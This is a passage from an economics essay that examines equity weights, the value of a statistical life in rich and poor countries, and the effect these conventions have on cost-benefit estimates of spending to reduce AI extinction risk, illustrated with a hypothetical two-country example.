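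A reference income also needs a date. In an earlier study, Tol converted each year's damage to dollars at that year's world average income, then discounted it at a rate based on growth in the region that suffered the damage. These steps are inconsistent, because damage valued at the world average income should be discounted at a rate based on growth in that average. The mistake roughly halves the estimate in the first scenario, from $50 to $26.

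The date of the reference income could matter much more for AI. If consumption in Rich grew by 10% a year, it would be 6.7 times higher after 20 years. At γ = 2, a given loss of utility would then be worth 45 times as many dollars to a person in Rich as it is today. An estimate in "Rich's dollars" could be based on Rich's consumption at either date.

Anthoff and colleagues recommend using the income of the country doing the analysis. That country then needs only to discount its own costs in the ordinary way before comparing them with the weighted damage. They accept that an analyst could weight every cost separately, but say this is hard when only total costs are available. They also warn that analysts may compare figures based on world average income with unweighted costs as if both were in the same unit.

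More recent estimates for methane follow this approach. *Equity Is More Important for the Social Cost of Methane than Climate Uncertainty* (Errickson, Keller and colleagues, 2021) puts the weighted damage from a tonne of methane at $8,290 for the United States and $134 for sub-Saharan Africa. In a commentary on that work, *The future costs of methane emissions*, Hammitt concludes that rich regions should spend much more on cutting methane than poor ones. This is consistent with the reference being only a unit, because the two figures describe the same harm, and a dollar of spending reduces an African's well-being more than an American's. Each figure is the right limit only for spending by its own region.

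### Where AI policy could mix the units

Nobody appears to have made this mistake in AI policy, since there are no published equity-weighted estimates of AI catastrophe, but it would be easy to make. An international panel estimating the global loss from an AI risk would have good reason to use world average income, to avoid favouring one country. A finance ministry in Rich might then compare the panel's $73 billion with the $100 billion that the safety programme would add to its budget, and reject the programme. It would make the same error with any programme costing Rich between $73 billion and $560 billion a year.

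Choosing a national reference income is also not enough if the money goes to people far above it, as a developer's profits may. Suppose a company wants to launch a system that carries a 0.01% risk of extinction and would earn its shareholders $100 billion a year. At Rich's reference income, the weighted loss is $56 billion, so the launch seems worthwhile even without counting what users gain. But shareholders tend to be richer than average. If they each consume $200,000 a year and the profits add only a little to that, a dollar of profit has a weight of 0.04. The $100 billion then counts as $4 billion, and profits alone no longer justify the launch.

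These two errors make AI risk look more acceptable than it should, but the bias can go the other way. Imagine that Rich's government considers a pause in AI development that would remove the 0.1% risk but cost Poor $100 billion a year in lost income. In unweighted dollars, this cost is much smaller than the $560 billion loss. With Poor's weight of 25, it is $2.5 trillion, and the pause clearly fails the cost-benefit test.

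### Whether a national government should use global weights

A government that avoids all of these errors still has to decide whom it represents. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, objected to how the British government and the European Commission were using equity weights. Both took estimates of global climate damage based on world average income and applied them to domestic policy.

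Europeans are richer than the world average, so their losses got a weight below one. Officials used no such weights for air pollution, so an illness in Europe counted for less if climate change caused it than if air pollution did. Anthoff and Tol call the resulting inconsistencies grave and say that no known theory justifies them. In their view, a government that adopts equity weights has to use them in every area of policy.

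The same practice would have odd results for AI. With world average income as the reference and γ = 2, a dollar lost in Rich has a weight of 0.13. If Rich's transport ministry valued a citizen's life at $10 million, its AI regulator would value the same life at $1.3 million. The government would spend nearly eight times as much to prevent a death on the roads as to prevent one from AI.

This part of the objection is an objection to the choice of reference income. If Rich uses its own average income instead, its average citizen gets a weight of one, and the regulator and the transport ministry agree. No choice of reference income can settle how much Rich's government should care about people in Poor. Anthoff and Tol offer four answers to that question, all of which value harm to a country's own citizens as those citizens do.

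The first is sovereignty, under which the government ignores harm abroad. Anthoff and Tol describe this as tough realpolitik, and the argument for it is that a government answers to its own voters. The obvious drawback is free-riding. Sovereignty gives the lowest estimate of carbon damage in every region Anthoff and Tol study, so if all governments followed it, they would do little about a problem they share.

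Under altruism, the government gives foreigners' welfare some fraction of the weight it gives its citizens' welfare. The argument for this is also democratic, since a government that acts for its voters should care about foreigners as much as its voters do. Anthoff and Tol use one-tenth as an illustration.

A country acting as a good neighbour counts the harm it does abroad in full, with equity weights based on its own income. This approach rests on the widely accepted duty not to injure others, and countries already give foreign visitors the same health and safety protection as citizens. If that duty were absolute, a country would have to stop emitting carbon altogether, so Anthoff and Tol treat the harm as a cost to weigh against other costs.

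With compensation, the government pays foreigners for the damage it does to them, because it feels morally obliged to or because a court orders it. No equity weight applies, because the government pays actual dollars and each one costs its citizens a dollar. It discounts future payments according to its own country's growth, since its citizens will make them.

The table shows what the four positions imply for a tonne of carbon in FUND, with γ = 1 and a pure rate of time preference of 1%. The last column applies the same positions to Rich's government and the 0.1% AI risk, with γ = 2.

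| Position | Carbon, United States | Carbon, sub-Saharan Africa | AI risk, Rich (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | $0.91 | $0.57 | $240 billion |
| Altruism (one-tenth) | $13.35 | $0.92 | $272 billion |
| Compensation | $33.76 | $18.85 | $253 billion |
| Good neighbour | $125.27 | $4.02 | $560 billion |

Compensation is expensive for poor countries because they would have to pay rich victims at rich countries' prices. For sub-Saharan Africa, it costs more than four times as much as being a good neighbour. Even so, Anthoff and Tol argue in *How should governments evaluate climate change impacts on foreigners?*, a summary for a general audience, that a liability treaty would most likely cut emissions more than an emissions treaty would.

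For carbon, the choice among the four positions changes the United States' figure by a factor of nearly 140. For extinction, the choice matters much less to Rich, because its own citizens would die too. Sovereignty alone gives 43% of the good-neighbour figure, and the $100 billion safety programme passes the cost-benefit test under all four positions. The positions give different answers only for programmes that cost Rich between $240 billion and $560 billion a year. So even a selfish government in a rich country has strong reasons to reduce the risk of extinction, if it takes the probability seriously.

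Two of the positions also work differently for AI than for carbon. One is compensation, which assumes that the victims survive to receive it. After an extinction nobody could pay or be paid, so Rich would have to pay Poor in advance for bearing the risk. Based on the value that people in Poor put on their own survival, the payment would be about $3.20 per person per year, which is a weak deterrent.

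The other difference is between altruism and being a good neighbour. An altruist cares about foreigners' welfare in general, while a good neighbour cares only about how its own actions affect them. Anthoff and Tol's formula for the good neighbour includes only damage. This makes little difference for carbon, which mostly does harm, but an AI system could kill people in Poor or make them much richer. A good neighbour with a duty only to avoid harm would count the danger to Poor and ignore the gains, whereas an altruist who gave foreigners full weight would count both and could accept a higher risk.

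## The monetary value of a life in rich and poor countries

A government that decides to count deaths in Poor needs a dollar value for them, but usually nobody has estimated one. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for usable VSL estimates from the 172 countries that the World Bank had classed as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 studies from 15 countries, all of which had reached middle or high income by then. For almost all other countries, analysts take a VSL from a rich country, usually the United States, and scale it down.

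### Carrying a VSL across borders

The usual formula, applied to the two-country example, is

VSL in Poor = VSL in Rich × (income in Poor / income in Rich)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. With Rich's VSL at $10 million and incomes in Poor a fifth of those in Rich, the figures for Poor are:

| Income elasticity ε | VSL in Poor | Payment to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk | Share of a year's consumption |
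|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.5 million | $447 | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | $2.8 million | $276 | 3.4% |
| 1 | $2 million | $200 | 2.5% |
| 1.2 | $1.4 million | $145 | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | $890,000 | $89 | 1.1% |
| 2 | $400,000 | $40 | 0.5% |

In Rich, the $1,000 payment is 2.5% of a person's consumption, so at an elasticity of one, people in both countries give up the same fraction of their consumption for safety. At an elasticity above one, poorer people give up a smaller fraction. This seems plausible, since food and other necessities take up a larger share of their budget.

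Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated the elasticity from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. They pooled 953 estimates of the VSL from 68 studies and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere, which was close enough to 1 that they recommended using 1. Starting from an American VSL of $9.6 million, they calculated values for 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda.

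But of the 13 foreign countries in their data, all except India and Pakistan are high-income. Surveys that ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death cover a wider range of countries. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses these surveys to estimate an income elasticity of about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

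Robinson and colleagues recommend a higher default elasticity of 1.5. They dropped estimates that implied an implausibly high or low VSL, compared the remaining 15 with the American figure, and got elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5. The filter probably explains part of this result, because it removed countries where the ratio of VSL to income was far higher than in the United States, and in a poorer country a higher ratio means an elasticity below one. But the filter is defensible, because it's hard to believe that people with a tenth of an American's income would spend a larger share of it to avoid a tiny risk.

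The choice of elasticity matters most for the poorest countries. For the average low-income country, Viscusi and Masterman's method gives a VSL of $931,000 at an elasticity of 0.52, $107,000 at 1, and $1,000 at 2. The last figure is less than two years' income, which can't be right for people with decades left to live. Robinson and colleagues therefore set a floor of 20 times annual income, reasoning that people should value their lives at no less than their expected future income.

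The VSL also depends on how income is measured. India's income per head in 2015 was $1,600 at market exchange rates but $6,060 after adjusting for local prices. Using the adjusted figure raises India's VSL nearly fourfold at an elasticity of one and more than sevenfold at 1.5. A VSL for Poor of between $890,000 and $2 million covers the main recommendations, though little evidence from poor countries supports any of them.

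### The dispute of 1995 and the EPA's choice

Calculations of this kind led to a dispute over the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The chapter on climate damage, by a team under the British economist David Pearce, drew on studies that valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in the poorest countries at roughly a tenth of that or less. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, led the criticism of these figures. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, told other governments that his country rejected the idea that the value of a life depends on income. Critics also objected that low values for deaths in poor countries made global damage look smaller and so weakened the case for cutting emissions.

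The economists replied that a VSL measures what people would pay for a little more safety, not what a person is worth. Pearce refused to revise the chapter, and it kept its numbers. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and the summary for policymakers said that economists had no agreed way to value statistical lives or to add them up across countries. Two years later, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, who had all helped write the chapter, published work on equity weights that moved the ethical question from how to value each death to how to add deaths up.

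EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which updated the American social cost of carbon, valued deaths abroad by local willingness to pay, according to Zito Guerriero and colleagues, so a death in a richer country counted for more. Shimberg (2023), in an undergraduate essay on the draft version, describes letting the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary with income as a break with the agency's past practice. Within the United States, agencies normally apply one VSL to everybody, rich or poor. If the VSL rises in proportion to a country's average income (an elasticity of one), a death in a country with a fifth of American income counts a fifth as much as the death of any American.

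An opinion piece in Common Dreams soon repeated the objection from 1995, arguing that the EPA's model "basically puts a higher value on richer lives".

### Three conventions

The EPA's convention of using local willingness to pay is more defensible than its critics usually allow. When the same people pay for a safety measure and benefit from it, using their own valuation respects their choices. Suppose a measure would cost each person in Poor $300 and remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death. At an elasticity of one, each would pay only $200 for it, so they would rather keep the money. A government that used Rich's VSL of $10 million would value the benefit at $1,000 per person and make them buy it.

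The case for local values is much weaker when somebody else creates the danger. A company in Rich could get a hazardous experiment through a cost-benefit test by moving it to Poor, where each expected death costs a fifth as much. As Zito Guerriero and colleagues note, the justification for local values is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which doesn't require anyone to pay the people of Poor for accepting the danger.

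Another convention multiplies local values by equity weights, just as it would for any other loss. At γ = 1, a death in Poor has a local value of $2 million and a weight of 5, so it counts as $10 million, the same as a death in Rich. The company can no longer save money by moving its experiment. People in Poor also don't have to buy safety they don't want, because the weight multiplies both their costs and their benefits. The $300 measure has a weighted cost of $1,500 and a weighted benefit of $1,000, so it still fails. This is the strongest argument for equity weights over the alternatives. The drawback is that the answer depends on γ, which people disagree about.

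The simplest convention uses one value for every life. Its supporters appeal to the equal dignity of all people, and they can point out that governments already use one value for their own citizens. It also doesn't require a view about γ. But somebody has to choose the value. With Rich's $10 million, the $300 measure would pass in Poor even though people there would pay only $200 for it. It would also pass with the average VSL across both countries, which is $3.6 million at an elasticity of one and makes the measure worth $360 per person in Poor. That average also values a life in Rich at about a third of what people there would pay.

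The choice among the three approaches greatly affects the social cost of carbon. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite estimates in which one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger when deaths are valued by local willingness to pay. Replacing local values with the global average raises the social cost of carbon from $237 to $380 per tonne. Equity weights can raise it by a factor of 50.

### When equity weights make every life equal

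Equity weights can give every life the same value, but only at one elasticity. Multiplying the formula for Poor's VSL by the weight on a dollar there, (income in Rich / income in Poor)^γ, gives

weighted VSL in Poor = VSL in Rich × (income in Poor / income in Rich)^(ε−γ)

If ε equals γ, the exponent is zero and a death counts the same everywhere. A person with a fifth of the income pays less for safety, and the weight cancels that difference. If ε is above γ, the weight offsets only part of the difference, and a death in Poor counts for less than a death in Rich. If ε is below γ, a death in Poor counts for more. The table shows the weighted value of a death in Poor when the value in Rich is $10 million.

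| Income elasticity ε | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $22 million | $50 million |
| 1.5 | $4.5 million | $10 million | $22 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $4.5 million | $10 million |

The top right corner should worry anyone who uses equity weights. It combines an elasticity of one, which Viscusi and Masterman recommend, with γ = 2, an ordinary choice in economics, and makes one death in Poor as bad as five in Rich. Even with the γ of 1.4 that US officials proposed in 2023, a death in Poor would count almost twice as much as one in Rich.

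That result doesn't follow from adding up utilities, though some people may welcome it as extra priority for the poor. If everyone has the same utility function, a richer person has at least as much utility to lose by dying, so a consistent planner would never count the poorer person's death as the greater loss. The result comes from taking ε from one literature and γ from another. To avoid it, an analyst has to use a lower γ or accept that people in poor countries value safety less, in dollars, than an elasticity of one suggests.

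### American lives in the analysis of catastrophe

None of this comes up in the two best-known calculations of how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, because both count only Americans.

In the January 2025 draft of his paper on spending, Jones takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much a typical American would give up to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In his model, the American spends part of their income on safety each year for about a decade. At the end there is a single chance of extinction, which is lower the more they have spent. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

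s/(1−s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage fall in the extinction risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of the person's remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000, V is about 180. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious value for η and sets δ at 1%. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so even cautious assumptions justify spending almost 2% of GDP a year.

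His full calibration gives a much higher figure. He assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if either the risk or the VSL is half as large, and rises to 29.5% if the American also cares about one future generation the size of the present population.

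Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the VSL and the time available. The optimal share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. This spread makes the average less informative, but it still shows that even small risks have a large expected cost when a life is valued at $10 million.

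Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the US government's methods to a set of policies against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that the policies would together cost less than $400 billion over a decade, with most of the money going to pandemic defences and perhaps up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They expect the policies to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

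The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. If Americans face the same odds as everyone else, the policies would save an expected 181,500 of the 330 million Americans. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest VSL that the US Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The policies pass the cost-benefit test, and would still pass if the analysis counted only Americans alive today, who receive about 80% of the benefit.

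These choices are deliberately conservative. With the Department's main VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The weak point is the assumed fall in risk. They defend 0.1 percentage points as a modest assumption, asking readers to imagine many versions of the world and judge whether the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On the other conservative assumptions, the policies would fail the cost-benefit test if the true fall were below about 0.06 percentage points.

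The 330 million people in this calculation are about 4% of the people the catastrophe would threaten. Shulman and Thornley leave out foreign lives because the benefits to Americans are enough to support their conclusion. They call the benefits to foreigners an additional reason to act, and point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners in its social cost of carbon.

### Counting the rest of the world

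In Jones's rule, a country's income affects the best share of output to spend on AI safety through V. If the elasticity is one, V is 180 everywhere, and a country with a fifth of American income should also spend 15.8% of its output. At an elasticity of 1.5, V falls to about 80 and the best share to about 7%. At 2, V is 36 and the country should spend nothing. If its government instead valued each citizen's life at the American $10 million, V would be 900, and the best share would be a third of its output every year for a decade. These figures all use Jones's other assumptions, including how much risk a year of the country's own output would remove.

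That last case shows that applying a single high value to every life can badly harm the people it is meant to respect, if they have to pay. When Rich pays, the choice of convention affects how much it should spend to protect everyone. The table gives the total value of an equal cut in everybody's risk of death, as a multiple of its value to the people of Rich alone. The rows with equity weights use Rich's income as the reference.

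| Convention | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local willingness to pay | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| One value, the average VSL | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| One value, Rich's VSL | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equity weights, γ = 1 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Equity weights, γ = 2 | 21 | 9.9 | 5 |

The first two rows have the same total, which is not true for carbon. Climate change kills mostly people in poorer countries, so valuing every death at the global average raises the total. Extinction kills everyone, and five billion people at the average of $3.6 million come to the same total as one billion at $10 million and four billion at $2 million. Valuing all lives equally therefore changes the total value of preventing extinction only if the single value is above or below the average.

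A recent global estimate shows how low that level can be. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) values every year of life at the world's GDP per head, $13,138, because a representative global value for a year of life is hard to find. This treats everyone equally but undervalues a year of life in both the United States and Poor. Jones's figure for an American is $250,000 a year, and even Poor's VSL of $2 million comes to $50,000 a year on the same basis.

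Shulman and Thornley's policies already pass a cost-benefit test when only Americans are counted, so counting foreigners wouldn't overturn their conclusion. It would matter for more expensive policies. In their example, a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs the United States more than it is worth to Americans on their conservative figures, but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. If each country in the group valued its citizens' lives at their own VSL, the group would be using local willingness to pay. Even that convention, the least generous to poor countries, can justify more spending than any one country would choose alone.

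How much more depends on the value of survival in Poor. An elasticity of one implies $50,000 a year. The earlier examples used $3,200 a year, which comes from Jones's utility function at γ = 2. With $3,200, counting everyone in Poor at local values would add only about 5% to the total for Rich.

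## Whether bounded utility makes poorer people's survival count for less

The figure of $3,200 for a year of life in Poor comes from a utility function that Jones fitted to the average American, applied to people who consume a fifth as much. This figure is less than half of what a person in Poor consumes in a year.

The evidence suggests that such a low value is mostly an artifact of the formula rather than a reflection of how poor people see their lives, though part of the effect remains after every reasonable correction.

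### Willingness to gamble

Jones discusses differences in income only briefly. He expects people in the poorest countries and low-income Americans to be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, because their marginal utility is high. He expects the rich and the very risk-averse to be much less willing.

His stopping rule turns this into numbers, because the highest yearly risk a person would accept under it is g/v(c). For growth of 10% a year, this gives:

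| Curvature γ | v in Rich | v in Poor | Acceptable yearly risk, Rich | Acceptable yearly risk, Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.6 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 25% |

Rich's figures are the same for every γ because Jones resets the constant ū each time so that v is always 6 at American consumption. Poor's figures are extrapolated from that one point and depend heavily on γ.

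The 25% rate applies at the very start of growth and drops quickly as people in Poor get richer. For a single 10% rise in consumption, adding up utilities exactly gives an acceptable risk of 18.5% in Poor, still more than ten times the 1.5% in Rich.

The two countries would also disagree about when to stop. In Jones's model, the best stopping point is the same level of consumption for everyone, wherever they start. With γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk, that level is about $63,000. Rich reaches it in four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. Poor, growing at the same rate, takes almost 21 years and accepts a 19% chance.

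At a 2% yearly risk, people in Rich would never switch the AI on. People in Poor would run it for over 14 years, until they consumed about $34,000 each, and accept a 25% chance that everyone dies. Under log utility they disagree less, because people in Poor would run it for only six years and accept an 11% risk, while people in Rich still wouldn't switch it on.

But the argument holds only if γ is high enough. A 10% raise is $4,000 in Rich and only $800 in Poor, so a person in Poor will accept more risk for the raise only if each dollar is worth enough more to them to make up for the smaller sum. With Jones's calibration, the two effects cancel at γ = 5/6, where ū is zero and v is 6 at every income. At γ = 0.7, the low value that some climate economists use for inequality between regions, v is 7.7 in Poor, and people there would accept a yearly risk of 1.3%, less than people in Rich would.

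### Three claims about poor people's lives

It is easy to slide from "poor people would take bigger risks" to "poor people's lives matter less". There are three separate claims here, and each uses a different measure of a year of life:

- Poor people accept more risk for the same percentage gain in consumption. This depends on v(c), a year's value as a multiple of the person's own consumption.
- Their survival is worth fewer dollars. This depends on the value of survival, u(c)/u′(c).
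- Their survival adds less to total welfare. This depends on utility itself, u(c).

| Measure of a year of life | Rich | Poor, γ = 1 | Poor, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of own consumption | 6 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Dollars | $240,000 | $35,100 | $3,200 |
| Utility | 6 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Dollars, with equity weights | $240,000 | $176,000 | $80,000 |

At γ = 2 the dollar values differ by a factor of 75, which is 25 times 3. The factor of 25 arises because a dollar does 25 times as much good in Poor, so people there would give up fewer dollars for the same benefit even if they wanted to live just as much as people in Rich do. The factor of 3 arises because, in the formula, a year of life has a utility of 6 in Rich and 2 in Poor.

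An equity weight removes the 25 and leaves the 3. With r as the reference income, the weighted value of a year of life is

(r/c)^γ × u(c)/c^(−γ) = r^γ × u(c)

With equity weights, the person's own consumption cancels everywhere except in u(c), so the gap narrows from 75:1 to 3:1, whatever the reference income.

People in Poor could be more willing to gamble even if the claim about total welfare were false. Suppose a year of life had a utility of 6 in both countries. At γ = 2, people in Poor would still accept a yearly risk of 8.3% for 10% growth, five times the risk that people in Rich would accept, because the extra consumption would do them much more good. Somebody may take a dangerous job to get out of poverty simply because poverty is so bad.

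For a global planner, the troubling claim is the one about total welfare. If a year of life has a utility of 6 in Rich and 2 in Poor, a planner who could give one more year to either one person in Rich or two people in Poor would choose the person in Rich. Many people would find that unacceptable, even though the planner counts everyone's utility equally and gives a dollar in Poor 25 times the weight of a dollar in Rich.

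### A ceiling without a floor

The problem is worse at lower incomes because, when γ is above 1, utility is bounded above but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones makes the constant ū large enough to keep utility positive for an American with $40,000, but it may not be large enough for someone poorer.

The table shows where the formula fails. The last column sums all future utility, using Jones's assumptions of 2% growth and a 2% discount rate that includes mortality.

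| Curvature γ | A year of life is worth less than a year's consumption below | A year's utility is negative below | Discounted future utility is negative below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $270 | $100 | $36 |
| 1.5 | $5,600 | $2,500 | $1,100 |
| 2 | $11,400 | $5,700 | $2,900 |
| 3 | $19,200 | $11,100 | $6,400 |

The first set of thresholds matters because of an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen, which Jones mentions in a note to his graph of v. People would surely give up their consumption to have their consumption, so v should perhaps never be less than one. For Poor, at $8,000 a head, v is already down to 0.4 at γ = 2.

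At γ = 3, a year of life has a utility of −6 in Poor and +6 in Rich. Taken literally, the formula implies that people in Poor should accept any risk of death for any gain, and that killing them would raise total welfare.

Equity weights, which are meant to give poor people more importance, then make the problem worse. In unweighted dollars, a year of life in Poor is worth −$1,920 at γ = 3, which barely affects the total for the two countries. The weight on a dollar in Poor is 125, so the weighted figure is −$240,000, which exactly cancels the value of a year of life in Rich. Because Poor has four times as many people, a planner who used these weights and looked only at this year's utility would count the extinction of both countries as a benefit.

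Jones calibrates his function to the US average income and uses it to study a world in which everyone has that income. He does not claim that poorer people's survival counts for less, and in an article on his work in Stanford GSB Insights (2024), he cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive. The problem arises when someone else applies the function to people with incomes far below $40,000, as in the example of Rich and Poor.

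Real countries fall below these lines too. Jones ran into a version of this problem in earlier work with Peter Klenow, another Stanford economist, on a welfare measure that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. In *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, Jones and Klenow (2016) acknowledge that some of their parameter values gave negative utility to some individuals in the poorest countries, and that this may understate welfare there.

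Under the US calibration with γ = 2, utility turns negative below 14% of average American consumption. In the household surveys that Jones and Klenow used, mostly from the early and mid-2000s, average consumption was about 7% of the American level in China and Indonesia, 5% in India and 1% in Malawi. The formula would therefore have implied that the average person in China and India, the two most populous countries, had a life worse than death. That was implausible even then, when China was much poorer than it is now.

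One possible reply is Jones and Klenow's point that utility can be negative in some periods and still positive over a lifetime. This helps if incomes are growing. At γ = 3, future utility in Poor is positive once the calculation includes permanent 2% growth, because later generations there are well above the line. At γ = 2, growth narrows the gap between the two countries from 3:1 to about 1.4:1. But the reply doesn't help with a country whose economy has stagnated, and people don't usually think their lives are worth living only because of future growth.

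Another reply is that some lives may really be that bad. This could be true of particular people in terrible circumstances, but the claim that it is true of everyone below $5,700 conflicts with how people behave. Jones and Klenow cite a study by Michael Kremer and colleagues of how rural Kenyan households valued clean water, which implied that they valued preventing a child's death at between $769 and $3,006. These values are above zero, though very low, and they may reflect how little cash the households had, or how much they knew about waterborne disease, more than what they thought a child's life was worth.

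### Low incomes in measures of world welfare

Economists who compare living standards across countries have to put some value on a year of life in poor ones, because people there have historically lived much shorter lives. Including longevity makes a large difference to the results. Earlier work based on income alone had found no reduction in inequality between countries up to the 1990s. Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, also counted gains in life expectancy and found that inequality had fallen.

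That finding depends on extra years of life in poor countries being worth having. With Jones's calibration at γ = 3, many of those years would have counted as losses for the countries that gained them.

Jones and Klenow largely avoid the problem by using log utility in their baseline. They set the constant so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, and let the formula produce values for the other 12 countries:

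| Country | Value of life at age 40 | In years of own consumption |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $5.86 million | 170 |
| Mexico | $1.16 million | 118 |
| China | $200,000 | 73 |
| India | $110,000 | 53 |
| Malawi | $10,000 | 13 |

These figures are calculated from a model rather than measured. Jones and Klenow cite the Kenyan study to support lower values in poor countries but call the wider evidence "admittedly scant". Malawi's figure is also below the minimum of 20 years' income that Robinson and colleagues recommend, so even log utility may give too low a value for the survival of the very poorest.

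Jones and Klenow found that short lives reduced measured welfare, relative to the United States, by about 32% in Malawi and 43% in South Africa, even though life expectancy was about 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa. They explain that the loss from each missing year depends on the utility of a year in that country, and Malawi is much poorer. Poverty can therefore make the measured loss from early death smaller, even where people die younger.

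The paper also reports an alternative that values missing years at American utility, which puts poor countries much further behind. Neither method is a mistake. The baseline values a missing year at local living standards, while the alternative treats it as the same loss everywhere.

### Separate calibration and a common value

One fix is to choose ū separately for each country instead of using American data for Poor. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, as Viscusi and Masterman recommend assuming, a year of life in Poor is worth $48,000. That is six years of consumption, the same multiple as in Rich. People in Poor would then accept a yearly risk of 1.7% for 10% growth, the same as people in Rich, so they would no longer seem more willing to gamble. With the elasticity of 1.5 that Robinson and colleagues recommend, they would accept 3.7%, which is also far below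 25%.

This works well for predicting what people in Poor would choose for themselves, but badly for comparing their survival with other people's. To make v equal 6 in Poor at γ = 2, ū has to be 35 instead of 7, which gives a year of life there a utility of 30. A death in Poor would then count five times as much as a death in Rich.

Suppose a person moves from Poor to Rich and comes to consume $40,000, the same as their new neighbour. The newcomer's utility would be 34 and the neighbour's would be 6. It's hard to justify counting the newcomer almost six times as much because of where they used to live.

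A planner could instead give every year of life the same value, say 6 units of utility, and use marginal utility only for changes in income. This gives each death the same weight in every country and never gives a life a negative value. Governments already do something similar when they use one VSL for all their citizens.

The drawback is that it can give two values to the same outcome, depending on whether a person is rescued before or after becoming rich. At γ = 2, moving someone from $8,000 to $40,000 raises their utility by 4. Rescuing a person in Poor and then making them rich therefore counts as 10 units of good, 6 for the rescue and 4 for the money. Rescuing a person who is already rich counts as only 6, even though in both cases someone who would have died is alive and consuming $40,000.

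I don't think this is a fatal problem, because someone can believe that everyone has an equal claim to survive without believing that every life contains the same amount of well-being.

But a planner who takes this view is no longer simply adding up utilities, and the usual derivation of equity weights from diminishing marginal utility no longer justifies the whole calculation.

### Priority to the worse off

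Prioritarianism uses one utility function for everybody but gives extra weight to benefits for people whose lives are going badly. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has done much to develop it for use in policy analysis. The planner applies a function that flattens out as utility rises, such as the square root or the logarithm, to each person's utility and adds up the results.

At γ = 2, if the planner takes the square root of each year's utility separately, the gap between Rich and Poor narrows from 3:1 to 1.7:1. No function of this kind can close the gap, because a year with a utility of 6 must still count for more than one with a utility of 2.

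Adler's version applies the function to utility over a whole life, which can change the answer. Suppose two 40-year-olds, one in Rich and one in Poor, each have constant consumption and 40 years left to live. The person in Rich has had 240 units of utility so far and will have 480 if they survive, while the person in Poor has had 80 and will have 160. Survival doubles the lifetime total in both cases, so with a logarithm the two deaths count equally. With a function that flattens faster, the death in Poor would count for more, because that person has had less utility so far.

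This result is appealing, but priority to the worse off can only be added if the utility function gives sensible values at low incomes. Negative utilities have no real logarithm or square root, and a function that did accept them would give even more weight to the supposed benefit of ending poor people's lives. The logarithm also fails for newborn babies, whose past utility is zero.

### A lower curvature

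The remaining repair is to choose γ so that a single utility function fits the evidence from both rich and poor countries. The income elasticity of the VSL says how far the value of survival should fall between Rich and Poor, and for each elasticity there is one γ that produces that fall:

| Income elasticity of the VSL | γ that fits | Year of life in Poor | Utility of a year, Rich relative to Poor | Utility is negative below |
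|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | $48,000 | 1.3 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | $21,500 | 1.5 | $1,000 |
| 2.7 | 2 | $3,200 | 3.0 | $5,700 |

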